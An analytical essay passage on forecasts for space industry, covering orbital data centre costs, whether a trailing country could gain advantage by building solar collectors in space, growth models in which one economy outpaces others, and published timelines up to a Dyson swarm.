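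BCG and Forethought also disagree about cooling. BCG considers it one of the main obstacles and expects it to take five to ten years to solve. Forethought thinks light carbon-fibre radiators could shed about 13 times as much heat per kilogram as those on the International Space Station and would account for 2–5% of the total cost. No one has yet flown radiators like these at the necessary scale.

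Companies may move to orbit before it is clearly cheaper, because permission to build on Earth is also hard to get. Forethought reports that connecting a new site to the grid takes up to five years in many American regions, and that local opposition had blocked or delayed over $98 billion of data centre projects by mid-2025. This weakens the argument that builders will fill the desert first, since a company that cannot get a permit for a desert site may choose orbit even if the desert would be cheaper.

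Still, these data centres would be only partly a space industry, because they would run on sunlight collected in space but factories on Earth would make every chip and panel. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, concedes in a February report by SatNews (2026) that putting 100 GW a year into orbit first requires making 100 GW of AI hardware a year on the ground. The amounts of power are also small compared with the growth in an industrial explosion. If industry on Earth started at 20 TW and doubled every year, it would add 1 TW, SpaceX's most ambitious yearly target, in less than four weeks.

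### Whether a country that is behind could leave first

A country that expected to fall behind in industrial growth on Earth might have a stronger reason to move industry into space than any data centre company. Whoever controlled even a small part of the sunlight that misses Earth could outproduce the whole planet. Some people who study space governance therefore worry that a weaker power could overtake its rivals by starting to build solar collectors in space while they were still building on Earth.

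They argue that the feedback loop would make an early start very hard to match. In one model based on the Mercury study, the first mover's collectors grow 80-fold in four years. If that project began with $500 million, a rival starting four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. The first mover might also hide the project by calling it asteroid mining, since thin collectors turned edge-on to Earth would be almost impossible to see.

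The 80-fold figure overstates the advantage, because the rival's money would be growing too. If industry on Earth doubled every year, it would be 16 times as large after four years, and spending $40 billion would then be as easy as spending $2.5 billion at the start. That would reduce the advantage of the head start from 80-fold to fivefold. If the rival's economy grew as fast as the collectors did, the head start would give no advantage.

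Leaving early makes sense only if industry grows faster in space than on Earth, or if being first brings some other advantage. If industry doubled every 12 months on Earth and every 20 months in space, then after ten years machines kept on Earth would have multiplied about 1,000-fold and machines sent to space 64-fold. A country that waited until Earth reached 6 PW could also launch 300 times as much as today with the same 1% of its power.

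Industry in space would probably grow more slowly at first than industry on Earth. It would have to import chips, work with poor materials and wait months for deliveries to anywhere beyond the Moon. Growth on Earth would slow later, as builders used up the best land and permits became harder to get. Space could therefore become the better place to expand before Earth was full. If that happened one or two doublings early, industry would start leaving on a large scale one to three years before the dates in the table.

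Another reply to the worry about a weaker power is that Earth has so much room for growth that the leader could win without going to space at all. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) sets out how. Under steady exponential growth, a country with 60% of world output keeps 60%. But if machines also do research, larger economies might grow faster than smaller ones. In its simplest model, a country's output after t years is

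Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is its starting output and k is the same for everyone. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units and everyone else, as a single bloc, with 40. By the time the leader has grown 300-fold, the increase that would take the world from 20 TW to 6 PW, the others have only tripled. The leader then has 99% of world output.

Earth has enough room for one country to pull far ahead if growth accelerates in this way and no technology spreads to other countries. Forethought doubts that the technology would stay in one country. Companies there would want to sell it abroad, rivals could steal or copy it, and most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. If growth were steady or the technology were easy to copy, no country would pull far ahead on Earth, and countries could end up competing in space instead.

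The leading country would have its own reason to move into space early. Its lead on Earth would be temporary, because growth there eventually stops and others catch up. Forethought points out that a country with 90% of world output could make its lead permanent by claiming 90% of the solar system before others caught up. It leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could claim nearly all of the solar system, which would depend on how easily the first to arrive could keep others out.

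Moving industry into space secretly would be slow. Growing from the 1.7 megawatts of NASA's lunar seed to 6 PW takes 32 doublings, so a small project that doubled once a year would need 32 years, twice as long as industry on Earth might need to reach the same size. Starting with 1 TW in space would cut that to under 13 years. But the data centre estimates imply that 1 TW of equipment would weigh 10 to 42 million tonnes, and nobody could launch that much unnoticed. A weaker country would have to choose between a project too small to matter for decades and one its rivals could see, copy or attack.

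### Published dates

Few people have published dates for space industry, and the nearest ones are for data centres.

| Event | Date | Whose estimate, and what it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit becomes the cheapest place for AI computing | 2028–29 | SpaceX; Starship flying cheaply and often |
| Orbital data centres match costs on Earth | 2029–31 | Forethought; Starship development staying on track |
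| They make up 10–15% of the AI data centre market | 2040 | BCG; customers paying extra for certain uses |
| Lunar industry no longer needs supplies from Earth | About 20 years after it begins | Metzger and colleagues; faster printing and better robots |
| A full swarm of collectors surrounds the sun | 31 years after the first array | Armstrong and Sandberg; machines that can do every task |

The consultancy Bain expects orbital data centres to begin scaling up in the early 2030s, which fits the second row. Forethought's fast scenario has up to 100 GW in orbit by the end of 2030, while its slow scenario has 4 GW in 2031. Neither scenario accounts for the possibility that AI speeds up the work.

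For large-scale space industry, one published forecast is that construction of a Dyson swarm will start between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when AI can do most human work, and will take between 20 and 60 years. Its author calls this a subjective opinion, based on conversations with people who study such projects and on a modified version of the Mercury model that uses asteroids and includes the cost of refining.

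Critics of that forecast think construction could go much faster. Growing from a million-tonne colony to the mass of Mercury takes about 47 doublings, or about four years if the colony doubles every month. If it doubles every year, growth would take 47 years, which is within the published range. The disagreement is therefore about the doubling time, which also determines the dates on Earth.

The range of start dates is too wide to show whether industry would leave early or late. A start in 2035 would require full automation by about 2030, and industry would have to leave before it had doubled twice on Earth. A start in 2060 could mean that full automation came in 2047–50 and industry left at 1 PW, or that full automation came in 2043–47 and industry left at 6 PW.
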